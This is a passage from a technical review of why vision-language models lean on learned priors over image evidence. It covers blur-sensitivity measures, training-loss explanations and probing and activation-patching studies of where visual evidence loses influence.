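Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive to blurring the region that a program had selected as relevant. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, 41.5% were insensitive to blurring that region, but only 6.0% were insensitive to blurring the whole image. That model clearly uses its images, but many of its answers hardly depend on the selected region. The 6.0% comes from one model, so it may not apply to the others.

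A low figure for the whole picture is compatible with the earlier finding that many answers stay the same under heavy blurring, because probabilities can change without changing the top answer. Similarly, when Lan and colleagues blacked out an object and asked whether it was in the picture, the models' preference for "yes" weakened but remained much stronger than with no image. Both the object and the rest of the scene had evidently contributed to the answer.

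The questions seem to affect sensitivity. Samples with a low VSI on one model tended to have a low VSI on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes the correlation to the samples and to similarities in how the models' encoders were trained.

### Why low sensitivity is not always an error

Half the questions in POPE, one of the three benchmarks, are about objects that are not in the picture. Blurring cannot hide an absent object, so a correct "no" should stay the same. Yet the detector found a region to blur for more than 97% of POPE questions, so it must often have selected something other than the object in the question. There is no obvious reason for a model's answer to change when such a region is blurred.

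It can also be reasonable for a model to keep its answer when the relevant region is blurred, because the outline or the rest of the scene may be enough to identify the object. If the picture agrees with a strong prior, as with the ordinary peacock, a model that follows Bayes' rule may become only slightly less certain after the blurring.

The relationship between sensitivity and errors varies by benchmark. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% in the fifth of samples with the lowest sensitivity (VSI) and made no errors in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, which tests simple visual details, the error rate was 15.0% in the lowest fifth and 25.0% in the highest. A model may depend heavily on an image region because the region is hard to interpret, and then misread it.

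VSI predicted errors best for a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on science questions. When Zhang blurred whole pictures, the wrong answer had the lower VSI in 87% of random pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, although there were only 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics, the figure was 29%, so its wrong answers usually had the higher VSI. Across the three main benchmarks, the model's ordinary confidence in its answer predicted errors best in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

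Low sensitivity is more informative on a conflict item. If a model answers that a three-legged peacock has two legs, and blurring the legs does not change its probabilities, the extra leg probably had little influence on the answer. This result would not show whether the encoder lost the information about the leg or the decoder failed to use it.

### Why attention weights are not proof of use

Researchers often display a model's attention weights as a heatmap over the picture, but these weights only partly determine each token's influence on the answer. In each attention step, the model transforms the vector of every available token, multiplies the result by that token's weight, and adds the products. A token with a large weight can therefore appear bright on the heatmap but contribute little if its transformed vector is small or carries no useful information.

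In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens in several VLMs received high attention whichever word the model was processing, even when the tokens showed nothing relevant to that word. Removing these tokens did not noticeably reduce performance.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered chest X-rays one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They compared these drops with heatmaps of the model's attention. If attention showed what the model used, covering the patches with the most attention should have caused the largest drops. Instead, the correlation between attention and drop size was slightly negative, at −0.10 for the medical model MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL. For MedGemma on a second set of X-rays, it was slightly positive, at 0.06.

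A positive correlation would not have been enough to show reliance on the input either. The correlation was 0.14 for LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, but that model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases.

If several patches show the same abnormality, covering one may not change the model's answer, even though the model uses them all. Covering patches still gives better evidence than a heatmap, because it tests whether the answer changes when the model loses part of the input.

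### Which measure answers which question

The best measure depends on what one wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model answer without the image? | Blind accuracy or the mirage score | Does not show what the model uses when it has the image |
| Do descriptions name absent objects? | CHAIR | Does not identify the cause |
| Do errors match a common expectation? | Bias rate | Assumes that models share the expectation |
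| Does a model keep its own prior answer when the image contradicts it? | Prior adherence rate | Does not separate perception failure from utilisation failure |
| How much does the image favour the correct answer? | VIG | A high value is possible even when the answer is wrong |
| Does the answer depend on the relevant region? | VSI | A low value can be correct |

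## Why does training produce models that lean on their priors?

Training rewards a model for predicting text, and the model can predict much of that text without the accompanying image or recording. The input helps it predict words such as the name of the animal in a picture, but helps very little with details that almost never vary, such as the number of legs. Other likely causes are training pairs whose text does not match the input, and preference data that a model can fit using the text alone. Controlled experiments support some of these explanations, while others rest mainly on argument.

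### How much the input can lower the loss

A model learns by reducing its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the training text. The loss for one token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. It is 0 bits if p was 100%, 1 bit if p was 50% and about 10 bits if p was 0.1%.

Even a perfect model has some loss, because several next words are often possible. The lowest average loss it can reach is the *entropy* of the next token, H, which measures how uncertain the token is given the information the model has. The most that an image can reduce the loss is the difference between two entropies, known as the *conditional mutual information*, I:

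I(next token; image | text so far) = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | image, text so far)

Ahmed and colleagues prove the same result for whole answers. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly I(answer; image | question). This gap is the sum of the gaps for the individual tokens.

Consider an invented caption: "This is a picture of a peacock with its tail open and with both of its feet on the grass." Suppose each of the 20 words is one token, and the image helps to predict only "peacock", "open" and "grass". A model that guesses at random among 32,768 tokens has a loss of 15 bits per token. Suppose that knowing how people write reduces this to 6 bits for each of those three words and 2 bits for each of the others, and that seeing the image further reduces the loss on each of the three words from 6 bits to 1.

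| | Random guessing | Text statistics | Text statistics and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 words that don't need the image | 255 bits | 34 bits | 34 bits |
| 3 words that do | 45 bits | 18 bits | 3 bits |
| Whole caption | 300 bits | 52 bits | 37 bits |

Text statistics remove 248 bits and the image removes another 15, so the model can achieve 94% of the possible improvement without using the image.

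Real captions show a similar contrast between words. *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (2021) tested LXMERT, an early model that fills in hidden words. In one caption, its loss for "motorcycle" was 3.96 without the image and 0.25 with it. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the image raised the word's probability from about 2% to 78%. In *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025), a standard VLM was best at predicting words such as "contains" and "in the", which hardly depend on the image.

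The 94% in the example overstates the problem for most VLMs, because they start from a language model that has already learned text statistics. When training on images begins, the loss is closer to 52 bits than to 300. Most of the remaining improvement comes from using the image, which helps explain why VLMs do learn to recognise peacocks.

By contrast, the word "both" is among the 17 that the model can predict without the image, because nearly all peacocks have two feet. Suppose again that one bird picture in a thousand shows an extra leg. Checking the legs would reduce the loss by about 10 bits on that picture but by almost nothing on the other 999. The average reduction would be at most 0.011 bits per caption, compared with 5 bits for "peacock" in the example. A model can therefore have an almost perfect loss without ever learning to check the legs.

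The bound is a mathematical result, but it applies to the best possible models and doesn't determine what a real network will learn. The claim that models miss extra legs because such pictures are rare in training is inferred from how the loss works. A direct test would vary how often altered objects appear in the training data.

### Why predictable details provide a weak training signal

A model that has little to gain from using the image may also be slow to learn to use it. With the standard loss, each training example raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the text alone gives "both" a probability of 99.9%, 1 − p is only 0.001. For "motorcycle", which has a probability of 2% without the image, it is 0.98.

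*Gradient starvation* occurs when a model learns one feature so easily that too little error remains for it to learn another. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this happens in VLMs because the language model is already good at predicting text when training on images begins. The calculation above suggests a narrower effect. The model should get too little practice at checking predictable details, but enough at recognising objects that the text leaves uncertain.

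Direct evidence of starvation comes from graph networks, which process linked items. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured the training signal in graph networks that had several types of data for each item. When all the data types shared one loss, the stronger type reduced it quickly and the signal for images soon faded. Giving the data types additional losses kept the image signal strong. The comparison was controlled, but graph networks differ greatly from VLMs.

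Evidence from VLMs is less clear. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) examined training in which one VLM learns to imitate another. It separated the weight changes that would improve the use of images from those that would improve the language prior, and found that standard training moved in a direction roughly midway between them. According to the paper, this compromise is inefficient because perception was the weaker skill. But the result does not suggest that the language signal crowded out the visual one.

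### When another input already predicts the answer

An input may receive little training signal because another input makes it redundant. Lian and colleagues show this for the instructions given to robot policies. The information that the instruction adds about the correct action has an upper limit:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the scene is known. If every training scene with a bottle comes with the instruction to pick up the bottle, this uncertainty is zero, and reading the instruction cannot reduce the loss. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, reading the instruction can reduce the loss by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

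A robot policy still needs the camera image, because an instruction to pick up a bottle doesn't specify where the bottle is. This may be why robot policies neglect language while VLMs more often neglect parts of the image. For a VLM, the word "peacock" in the question or the caption so far can make the image of the bird's legs nearly redundant.

Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevent a policy from learning to depend on the instruction. A more cautious conclusion is that a policy that uses the instruction and one that infers the task from the scene can have the same loss, so which one training produces may depend on the network's design or earlier training.

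Lian and colleagues trained policies without instructions, which gave controlled evidence that the scene alone is often enough, as it was on most of the LIBERO tasks described earlier. But instructions did add some information in more varied recordings of real robots, where the loss was 0.13 without them and 0.08 with them. The researchers call these losses comparable, though the first is over 60% higher.

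### Can a strong decoder learn to ignore its input altogether?

An older kind of model shows that a decoder can do so. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) for text has an encoder that turns a sentence into a short vector, called a latent code, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the sentence from it. Training maximises:

average log-probability of the sentence given its code − cost of the code

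The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes for this sentence and a fixed distribution used for all sentences. It is zero if the code doesn't depend on the sentence, and it rises as the code carries more information.

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes a decoder that predicts each word from a latent code and the previous words. In most training runs, the KL divergence term of the loss fell to zero and the model became an ordinary language model that didn't use the code. This failure is known as *posterior collapse*.

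With special training methods and a normal decoder, the code carried only about 2 nats of information per sentence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When the researchers weakened the decoder by hiding all the previous words from it, the code carried 15 nats, and the VAE predicted sentences better than a language model with the same restriction. This is good experimental evidence that a decoder's ability to predict words from earlier words can reduce its use of another source of information.

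Bowman and colleagues attribute the collapse to the course of training. The decoder first picks up the patterns that are easiest to learn from the previous words, and once it ignores the code, the encoder receives almost no training signal. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argue in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that even perfect training would lead the model to ignore the code if the decoder is powerful enough to model the sentences without it. Using the code would then bring no benefit, and an imperfect encoder would make the training objective worse.

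The second explanation does not apply to most VLMs. Their loss does not penalize using the image, and the image contains information about the next word that the earlier words do not. If this conditional mutual information is above zero, the best model uses the image, however good its decoder is. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) makes a similar point about a modified VAE, in which even a decoder with unlimited capacity should, in theory, benefit from the representation it receives.

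The explanation based on the course of training could still apply. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes collapse as a local optimum, which small changes to the weights cannot improve. According to *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020), such optima may arise even without the approximation that VAEs normally use, and the mechanism is not well understood.

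The training of captioning models partly resembles posterior collapse. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the models did learn to use the picture, though seemingly only after they had learned to write fluently. VLMs use images far too well for posterior collapse to describe them as a whole, but the analogy is more plausible for individual details that the text nearly always predicts.

### Far more text than images

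Language models learn from far more text than image-text pairs. For the largest experiment in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a trillion tokens of text before adding 2.5 million captioned images and 7 million instruction examples. Even if each of those 9.5 million examples had 500 tokens of text, they would add up to less than 0.5% of the earlier text.

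Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, suggest that this imbalance makes VLMs trust text too much, and support the idea with a theoretical analysis. Their experiments show the behaviour but do not isolate its cause. They gave ten VLMs false descriptions of pictures and counted how often the models followed the text rather than the picture when the two led to different answers. On questions about everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 85.5% of these cases, but Claude Sonnet did so in only 9.6%.

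All ten models probably learned from much more text than image pairs, so the imbalance alone cannot explain such a wide range. The share fell to 67.6% in a LLaVA-NeXT model with a larger language model. As in the tests by Barua and colleagues, trusting a description in the prompt is different from relying on a learned expectation. The imbalance is a reasonable explanation for prior dominance, but its support is mostly theoretical.

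### How priors learned from text also help

Training VLMs on less text would probably make them worse. Han and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments in which they varied the language model's size or training text, then trained it on images. They use "visual prior" to mean any knowledge or skill learned from text that helps with vision, which is broader than an expectation about the answer.

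Models trained on more text generally answered questions about images more accurately. For models with 3 billion parameters, accuracy also kept improving as the share of reasoning text, such as code and mathematics, rose to 75%. Some text about how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual descriptions.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained two models on the same kind of data with the images removed before the usual training on images and questions. This "blind" stage raised the models' average scores on visual benchmarks by about 0.9 points. Scores rose by about 2 points on questions that require knowledge, but fell by 0.7 points on reading text and 1.0 points on reading charts. The pattern makes sense if the blind stage strengthened priors, because knowledge can help to answer a science question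 but rarely reveals the number on a particular chart.

These differences are small, and some of the gain probably comes from better guessing, since the knowledge benchmarks include MMMU, which models can often answer without images. Han and colleagues advise against making the blind stage standard because it encourages models to answer when no image is present. They did not use conflict items, so their results cannot show whether the text that improves average accuracy also makes prior dominance more common.

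### When the training text does not match the input

People often write captions that mention things outside the picture. For example, a photograph might have the caption "Grandma's birthday, just before the cake arrived". Giving "cake" a high probability reduces the loss on this caption, even though the photograph shows no cake. If many birthday captions mention an absent cake, even a model that fits the data perfectly will sometimes mention a cake that isn't in the picture.

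In this case, the loss not only gives the model little incentive to use the image but also favours the unsupported word. Whisper probably transcribes silence as subtitle credits for the same reason, though the evidence is indirect. A controlled test would train the same recogniser with and without the mismatched subtitles.

In the closest experiment on captions, Dai and colleagues trained an image captioning model on different data before its final training on MSCOCO. Without this extra stage, the model named an absent object in 11.6% of its captions for MSCOCO pictures and 33.5% of its captions for pictures with unfamiliar objects. Training first on Visual Genome, whose short captions each describe one part of a picture, reduced these rates to 9.8% and 13.9%. Using a larger set of three million web captions instead gave rates of 10.9% and 14.5%.

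This is controlled evidence that training captions affect hallucination, but only weak evidence about mismatches. The web captions also helped a lot, presumably because the model saw many more kinds of objects. The model trained on Visual Genome named slightly fewer objects per caption, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

If every training question comes with the right image, the loss does not depend on what the model does with a blank or wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, when given a blank or wrong image, the model answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies the question.

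Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images, as in ordinary training, raised its accuracy on valid images from 49.0% to 56.2%. It also made the model much worse at recognising when it lacked the evidence to answer, as the share of blank or wrong images it treated as valid rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

The comparison is controlled, but the model may partly have learned a style of answering. Telling the original model to answer directly was enough to raise its rate to 89.9%. The experiment also tests what happens when evidence is missing, so it does not show that the same training would make a model ignore a visible third leg.

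### Preferences that a model can learn without the image

After learning to predict text, many models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A model can often do this without using the image if the preferred answers have a recognisable style.

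In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Bunny, a small VLM, on 10,000 such pairs, one with the images and one without. The two versions scored similarly on a hallucination test, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. They conclude that DPO can lead a model to neglect the image.

The experiment is controlled, but the conclusion goes somewhat further than the result supports. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a 0-to-6 scale, so there was little improvement for the images to explain. The result shows that the images added little to this training, but it doesn't show that the trained model used its images less than before.

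*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from *reward models*, which learn to score answers and can then guide the training of other models. In experiments with three sets of preference data, reward models trained and tested without images were on average only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than those trained and tested with images. Models trained with images lost just 2.8 points when tested without them.

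On one dataset, POVID, the text-only model chose the preferred answer 99.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the image can resolve at most about 0.05 bits of uncertainty per pair, so learning to use the images would barely improve a model's predictions. POVID's rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations added, which often introduced irrelevant descriptions. A reward model can learn to penalise such descriptions without checking whether they are true.

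These shortcuts work less well on new data. When the researchers tested the reward models that were given images on datasets they hadn't been trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. These models were 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that the text-only models got wrong than on pairs that the text-only models got right. Such a large gap suggests that the models given images had learned many of the same shortcuts, though some of the pairs that the text-only models got wrong may simply have been harder.

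Training with such a reward model, like training on CIDEr scores, could favour plausible guesses over less familiar answers that fit the picture. The experiments show that preference data can teach text-only shortcuts, but it is still an inference that those shortcuts make a VLM more likely to count two legs on a three-legged peacock.

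## Where inside the model does the evidence lose its influence?

Evidence about large, simple properties, such as an object's colour or an animal's extra leg, often passes through the vision encoder and remains detectable deep inside the language model. Several experiments suggest that the middle and later parts of the language model determine whether this evidence or the prior prevails. Finer details, such as small print, can fade in the encoder before they reach the language model. Almost all of this research uses models with public weights, because it requires access to a model's internal vectors.

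The language model in a VLM is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer first uses attention to add information from other tokens to each token's vector, then transforms each vector separately with a small network. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector after the final layer. Information about a third leg starts in the image tokens, so it can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the last token.

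### How researchers read and change internal vectors

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's internal vectors. To test whether a model represents the number of legs in a picture, they record its vectors for many pictures, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the vectors contain information about the number of legs.

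The model may still not use that information. Its vectors also contain details irrelevant to the question, such as whether a photograph is dark, and later layers can leave any of this information unused. A probe can also compute something that the model never does. If the vectors record only a bird's outline, a powerful enough probe could learn to count the legs from that outline.

A failed probe is inconclusive too. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that many probes average the vectors of all the patches in an image, which can hide a small detail. It therefore keeps the encoder fixed and compares this kind of probe with one that selects the relevant patches first. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders. When its probes did little better than probes trained on shuffled answers, it concluded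 only that they had recovered little information, since the information might still have been there.

*Activation patching* tests more directly whether a model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as images of a two-legged and a three-legged peacock, copy some internal vectors from one run into the other, and let that run finish. If the output changes, the copied vectors affect it. A related test, *ablation*, disables part of the model to see whether the answer depends on it.

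A *steering vector* is a direction along which researchers shift a model's internal vectors to produce a behaviour, such as following the image. Some remedies for Whisper's invented text work in a similar way. If steering succeeds, the direction can control the behaviour, but the model may not use that direction when it isn't being steered.

### When the encoder registers a change but the answer stays the same

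Zhang studied 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B had a low Visual Sensitivity Index, meaning that blurring the relevant part of the picture barely changed the model's output. Probes trained on the encoders of six VLMs could tell the blurred pictures from the clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples.

The difference between these figures, 66 to 71 points for each model, overstates the gap between what the encoder represents and what the language model uses, though Zhang treats the two as the same. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so even an encoder that could not detect the blur at all would show a gap of about 40 points. Qwen3-VL's rate of changed answers is also low partly because Zhang chose the samples on which its output hardly changed.

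Detecting blur is easier than identifying what it has hidden, and some answers should have stayed the same after blurring. The probes scored 86% to 91% on samples where blurring had a large effect, so the encoders may have registered the change less clearly in the insensitive cases. The results show that encoders often register a change that has little effect on the output, but not that they preserved the detail needed for the answer.

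### Following a count through the layers

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance*, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to read a count from the last token's vector while the model processed pictures from VLMBias, the benchmark of altered familiar things. They then examined the cases in which two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL had given the usual count for an altered picture.

A probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. The researchers counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on pictures it had not been trained on. In later layers, the usual count became dominant.

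The true count was therefore readable in roughly half of the errors or more. The other errors may be perception failures, or the probes may have missed the information. The figures could also be too high, because every altered animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg. A probe that detected something odd about an ostrich might predict "three" even if the model did not represent the number of legs.

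To test whether these vectors affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The 3B model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. The researchers ran the model on an ordinary picture, replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from the altered picture, and measured how far the log-odds moved toward the altered picture's count.

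Swaps in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The average shift was 0.067 for a swap just before layer 27 of the model's 36 layers and 0.227 for a swap just after that layer's attention step. It reached 0.301 for a swap at the end of the model.

In the middle layers, a probe could often read the true count from the last token's vector, yet replacing that vector made almost no difference to the answer. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that the vector influences the answer. One likely reason for the swap's small effect is that it left the ordinary picture's image tokens in place, so later attention steps could still take information from them. If so, the jump at layer 27 may mark where the last token receives most of the count information that affects the answer.

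The shift is also very small. A swap at the final layer replaces everything the model uses to choose the next word, so 0.301 is the full average effect of showing the altered picture. It multiplies the odds of the true count by only about 1.35, whereas the sharp photograph in the first section justified a factor of 10,000. The swaps show that weak evidence arrives late, but they do not identify a layer that suppresses a strong signal.

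The researchers did the swaps only on the 3B model. Their evidence for the 7B model and a LLaVA model is correlational and shows a similar pattern. Altering the picture changed the probes' readings in all three models, but those changes consistently predicted changes in the output only in roughly the last quarter to two fifths of the layers.

### Does a model encode a colour less well when it gets it wrong?

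If a model calls a blue banana yellow because it fails to perceive the colour, it should represent the blue less clearly when it answers wrongly than when it answers correctly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this on ten VLMs with 493 pictures of recoloured objects. Their probes could detect the colour information as early as a tenth of the way through the language model, and were about equally confident whether the model went on to name the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour.

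This comparison of right and wrong answers is stronger evidence of utilisation failure than a successful probe alone. The paper also found that models were more often right when the picture's colour had a larger lead over the usual colour in the final layer's scores, but this is true almost by definition because those scores determine the answer.

The researchers then copied vectors from a run with a normal yellow banana into a run with the blue one. Copying the last token's vector at an intermediate layer switched at most 1% of answers to the usual colour. Copying the vectors of all tokens switched 60% to 84%. In most of the models, copying only the image tokens' vectors produced nearly the whole effect, while copying only the text tokens' vectors had almost no effect.

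So at that stage, the colour information that matters is still in the image tokens. But the experiment doesn't show where the prior overrides that information, because replacing the image tokens is much like showing the model a yellow banana, for which "yellow" is the right answer.

### Redrawing the picture from inside the model

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li and colleagues used an image generator instead of a classifier. They trained it to redraw the picture from the image tokens' final-layer vectors in three small VLMs, all of which had scored close to zero on the altered animals in VLMBias. They left the VLMs unchanged and trained the generator only on ordinary photographs, so nothing in its training would obviously lead it to add a leg.

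Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for each of the other two models. In smaller tests, altered colours, sizes and weights survived in 92% to 98% of pictures, but fine texture did not survive well.

The final layer's image vectors cannot affect the answer, because no later layer uses them. But each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the shape of the extra leg must have been available earlier too. This is good evidence that the encoder had not discarded the information about the leg.

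A generator can redraw a bird's three legs from information about the bird's shape, without anything in the model representing the number three. The redrawing is therefore weaker evidence that the model counted the legs than that it encoded them. Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the evidence and failed to use it, but the models may have failed at counting, the step in between.

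### Can a model choose between the image and its prior?

Li and colleagues also tested whether models can answer from either the picture or general knowledge on request. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 questions about altered pictures. Each question has one answer that fits the picture and another that fits general knowledge. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds it. The questions cover colour, number, size, weight, and a mixed group about places, times and similar facts.

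Each model gets every question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. *Pair accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model both times gives the answer that fits the instruction a higher probability than the other answer. A model that always favoured the same source would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 25%.

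The table gives averages for six models with up to 9 billion parameters:

| Condition | Follows the evidence when it should | Follows the prior when it should | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Steered, without an instruction | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned for the task | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
| Original models, with a sentence instead of a picture | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% |

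The original models wrongly preferred the usual answer in 54% of cases when told to use only the image, and the image's answer in 31% of cases when told to ignore the image. Their pair accuracy was 32.8% on colour, 2.8% on number and 0.5% on weight.

In the last row, a sentence states what the picture would have shown. The models followed this evidence far more often but were no better at setting it aside. The comparison favours text because the sentence gives the answer, whereas a model has to work out a number or a weight from a picture.

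To find where the choice takes place, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,136 questions from the mixed group, then copied the outputs of attention steps between runs with opposite instructions. In all six models, a band of no more than 12 layers in the middle or upper part of the network controlled which source the model followed. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for this test, so the bands may partly result from the fine-tuning.

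Within these layers, the researchers learned a single direction, u, that encoded the choice of source. To steer an original model, they changed the last token's vector, h, as follows:

new h = h − (component of h along u) + c × u

The number c has one value for following the image and another for following the prior. For example, if a vector's component along u is 3 and c is 8 for following the image, the component becomes 8 and the rest of the vector stays the same. The prompt no longer needs an instruction, because the choice of c replaces it.

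Steering raised pair accuracy from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered it to 5.9%, so the gain depended on the particular direction. But steering toward the image made the models favour the image's answer only 9 points more often than the instruction had, and they still failed on 45% of the questions, so much of the problem evidently lies outside this one direction. The original model also may not normally use a direction that researchers learned for steering.

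*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* examined smaller components called attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention step. For each of its five models, it kept only the recoloured objects for which the model could name both the colour in the picture and the object's usual colour. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had an unusually large effect on these answers.

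Disabling the heads that promoted the requested answer switched 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. For colour, these models seem to report what is in the picture by default and to need particular heads to report the prior. But the questions with the word "usually" were requests for the prior, so the same heads may not be responsible when a model gives the usual answer to a question about what is visible.

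### Right about the evidence and wrong about the answer

A model's answers to simpler questions can also show what it has perceived. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* gave five VLMs pictures and sentences with a missing word. For example, "Some women are playing __ on the beach" came with a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Separate questions then tested whether the model could detect that someone was playing soccer, match each group to its game, and reject the false pairings.

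The study measured the prior by removing the picture and comparing the probability of the model's own word with that of the correct word. When a model had answered all the separate questions correctly, it completed the sentence correctly 90% to 96% of the time if the prior favoured its own word by at least 99 to 1, and 93% to 98% of the time if the prior was weaker. The difference was between 1.8 and 7.8 percentage points for every model.

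These small differences all go in the expected direction, but some rest on few cases. The largest is between 1 error in 43 cases and 10 in 99. Models that had passed all the questions were still right at least nine times in ten, so a strong prior rarely overrode evidence they had clearly identified.

The rewordings that weakened the prior were small, such as changing "a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her" to "a mushroom that a woman is holding in front of her". Some altered the model's final word but not its answers to the separate questions. The researchers selected the rewordings, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

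Most errors that followed the prior occurred in models that had not passed every question. In these cases, four of the models usually confirmed that the right activity was present (64% to 93%) and matched it to the right people (74% to 89%), but rejected false pairings only 16% to 30% of the time. The correct answer to the first two kinds of question was always "yes", so a model that tends to agree would pass them without much evidence. Some of these models may have detected soccer and volleyball without working out who was playing which.

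### Can probes detect an answer that did not need the image?

*Mirage Probes* extended the idea of a mirage to answers given with an image, and looked inside models for signs that they had not relied on the image. An answer was labelled "mirage-like" if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it responded that it could not answer. The researchers also reworded questions to get matched pairs, in which the same image and nearly the same question produced one answer of each kind.

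On these pairs, linear probes on the main vectors of two language models distinguished the two kinds of answer with 57% to 75% accuracy. A classifier using only the answers' words scored 45% to 67%. The vectors therefore seem to contain some extra information about whether a model depends on the image, but not enough to detect this reliably.

Probes that used the difference between a model's vectors with and without the image reached up to 97%. That figure is less impressive because the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. The labels also show only indirectly whether the model used the image.

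The researchers found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector. For the matched pairs, this result was almost guaranteed, because an encoder that receives only the picture produces the same output for both questions. Poor encoding could still make some mirages more likely.

*Mirage Probes* suggests that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. The probes worked best on a set of radiology questions with little text to guess from, which fits this idea. The researchers present it as a hypothesis and have not tested it by changing the models' internal vectors.

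### What encoders lose

Encoders discard detail. *ResVision* (2026) compared the early patch vectors in Qwen 3.8's encoder with the image tokens it outputs. Fine structure was weaker in the output tokens and harder for a linear probe to recover.

An encoder may lose detail more because of its training than because it lacks space for it. *UniSpace* (2026) replaced an encoder's learned first step with a random one and left the later layers unchanged. The two versions preserved about the same amount of detail after the first step, but more could be recovered from the deep layers of the random version, so the later layers could evidently carry it. With its learned first step, the encoder suppresses detail that does not help it recognise what a picture shows.

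Evidence can also be lost between the encoder and the answer. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) asked VLMs to copy the contents of a grid cell by cell. Their accuracy collapsed as the grids grew, but probes on the encoders of two of the models recovered much more of the contents. Even on a 64-by-64 grid, the probes did far better than the 33% expected from guessing. The probes used the vectors from just before a step that compresses them into fewer tokens, so the loss could occur in that step or in the language model.

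Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, measured both kinds of failure on the same text passages by turning them into pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B could copy out the words needed for the answer in 49% of cases when the letters were 9 pixels tall and in 86% at 15 pixels. Most of the failures at 9 pixels are probably perception failures, because the larger pictures contained the same text.

At 15 pixels, the model still had trouble using words that it could read. On questions whose answers it had transcribed, it was right 66.4% of the time when working from its own transcript, but only 55.7% when working from the picture. The gap was larger, at 15.4 points, on invented records that no prior could help with, so a model can fail to use what it reads even without a competing prior.

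The information may become usable too late. Shi cut off attention one layer at a time and found that the answer draws on the picture between layers 14 and 30 of 36. The written words become readable in the image tokens' vectors only from layer 24. Shi estimates that 81% of what the answer takes from the picture arrives before the model has turned the letters into words. If counts and names also take many layers to form, the familiar answer could start forming first, but nobody has tested this on conflict items.

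The gap was small for GPT-6.1, at 3.6 points, and absent for Gemini 4, which reasons before it answers. Two smaller reasoning models also had small gaps, which grew to the usual size when Shi prevented the models from reasoning. Models seem to use the evidence more easily when they first put it into words.

### Which failures does each account explain?

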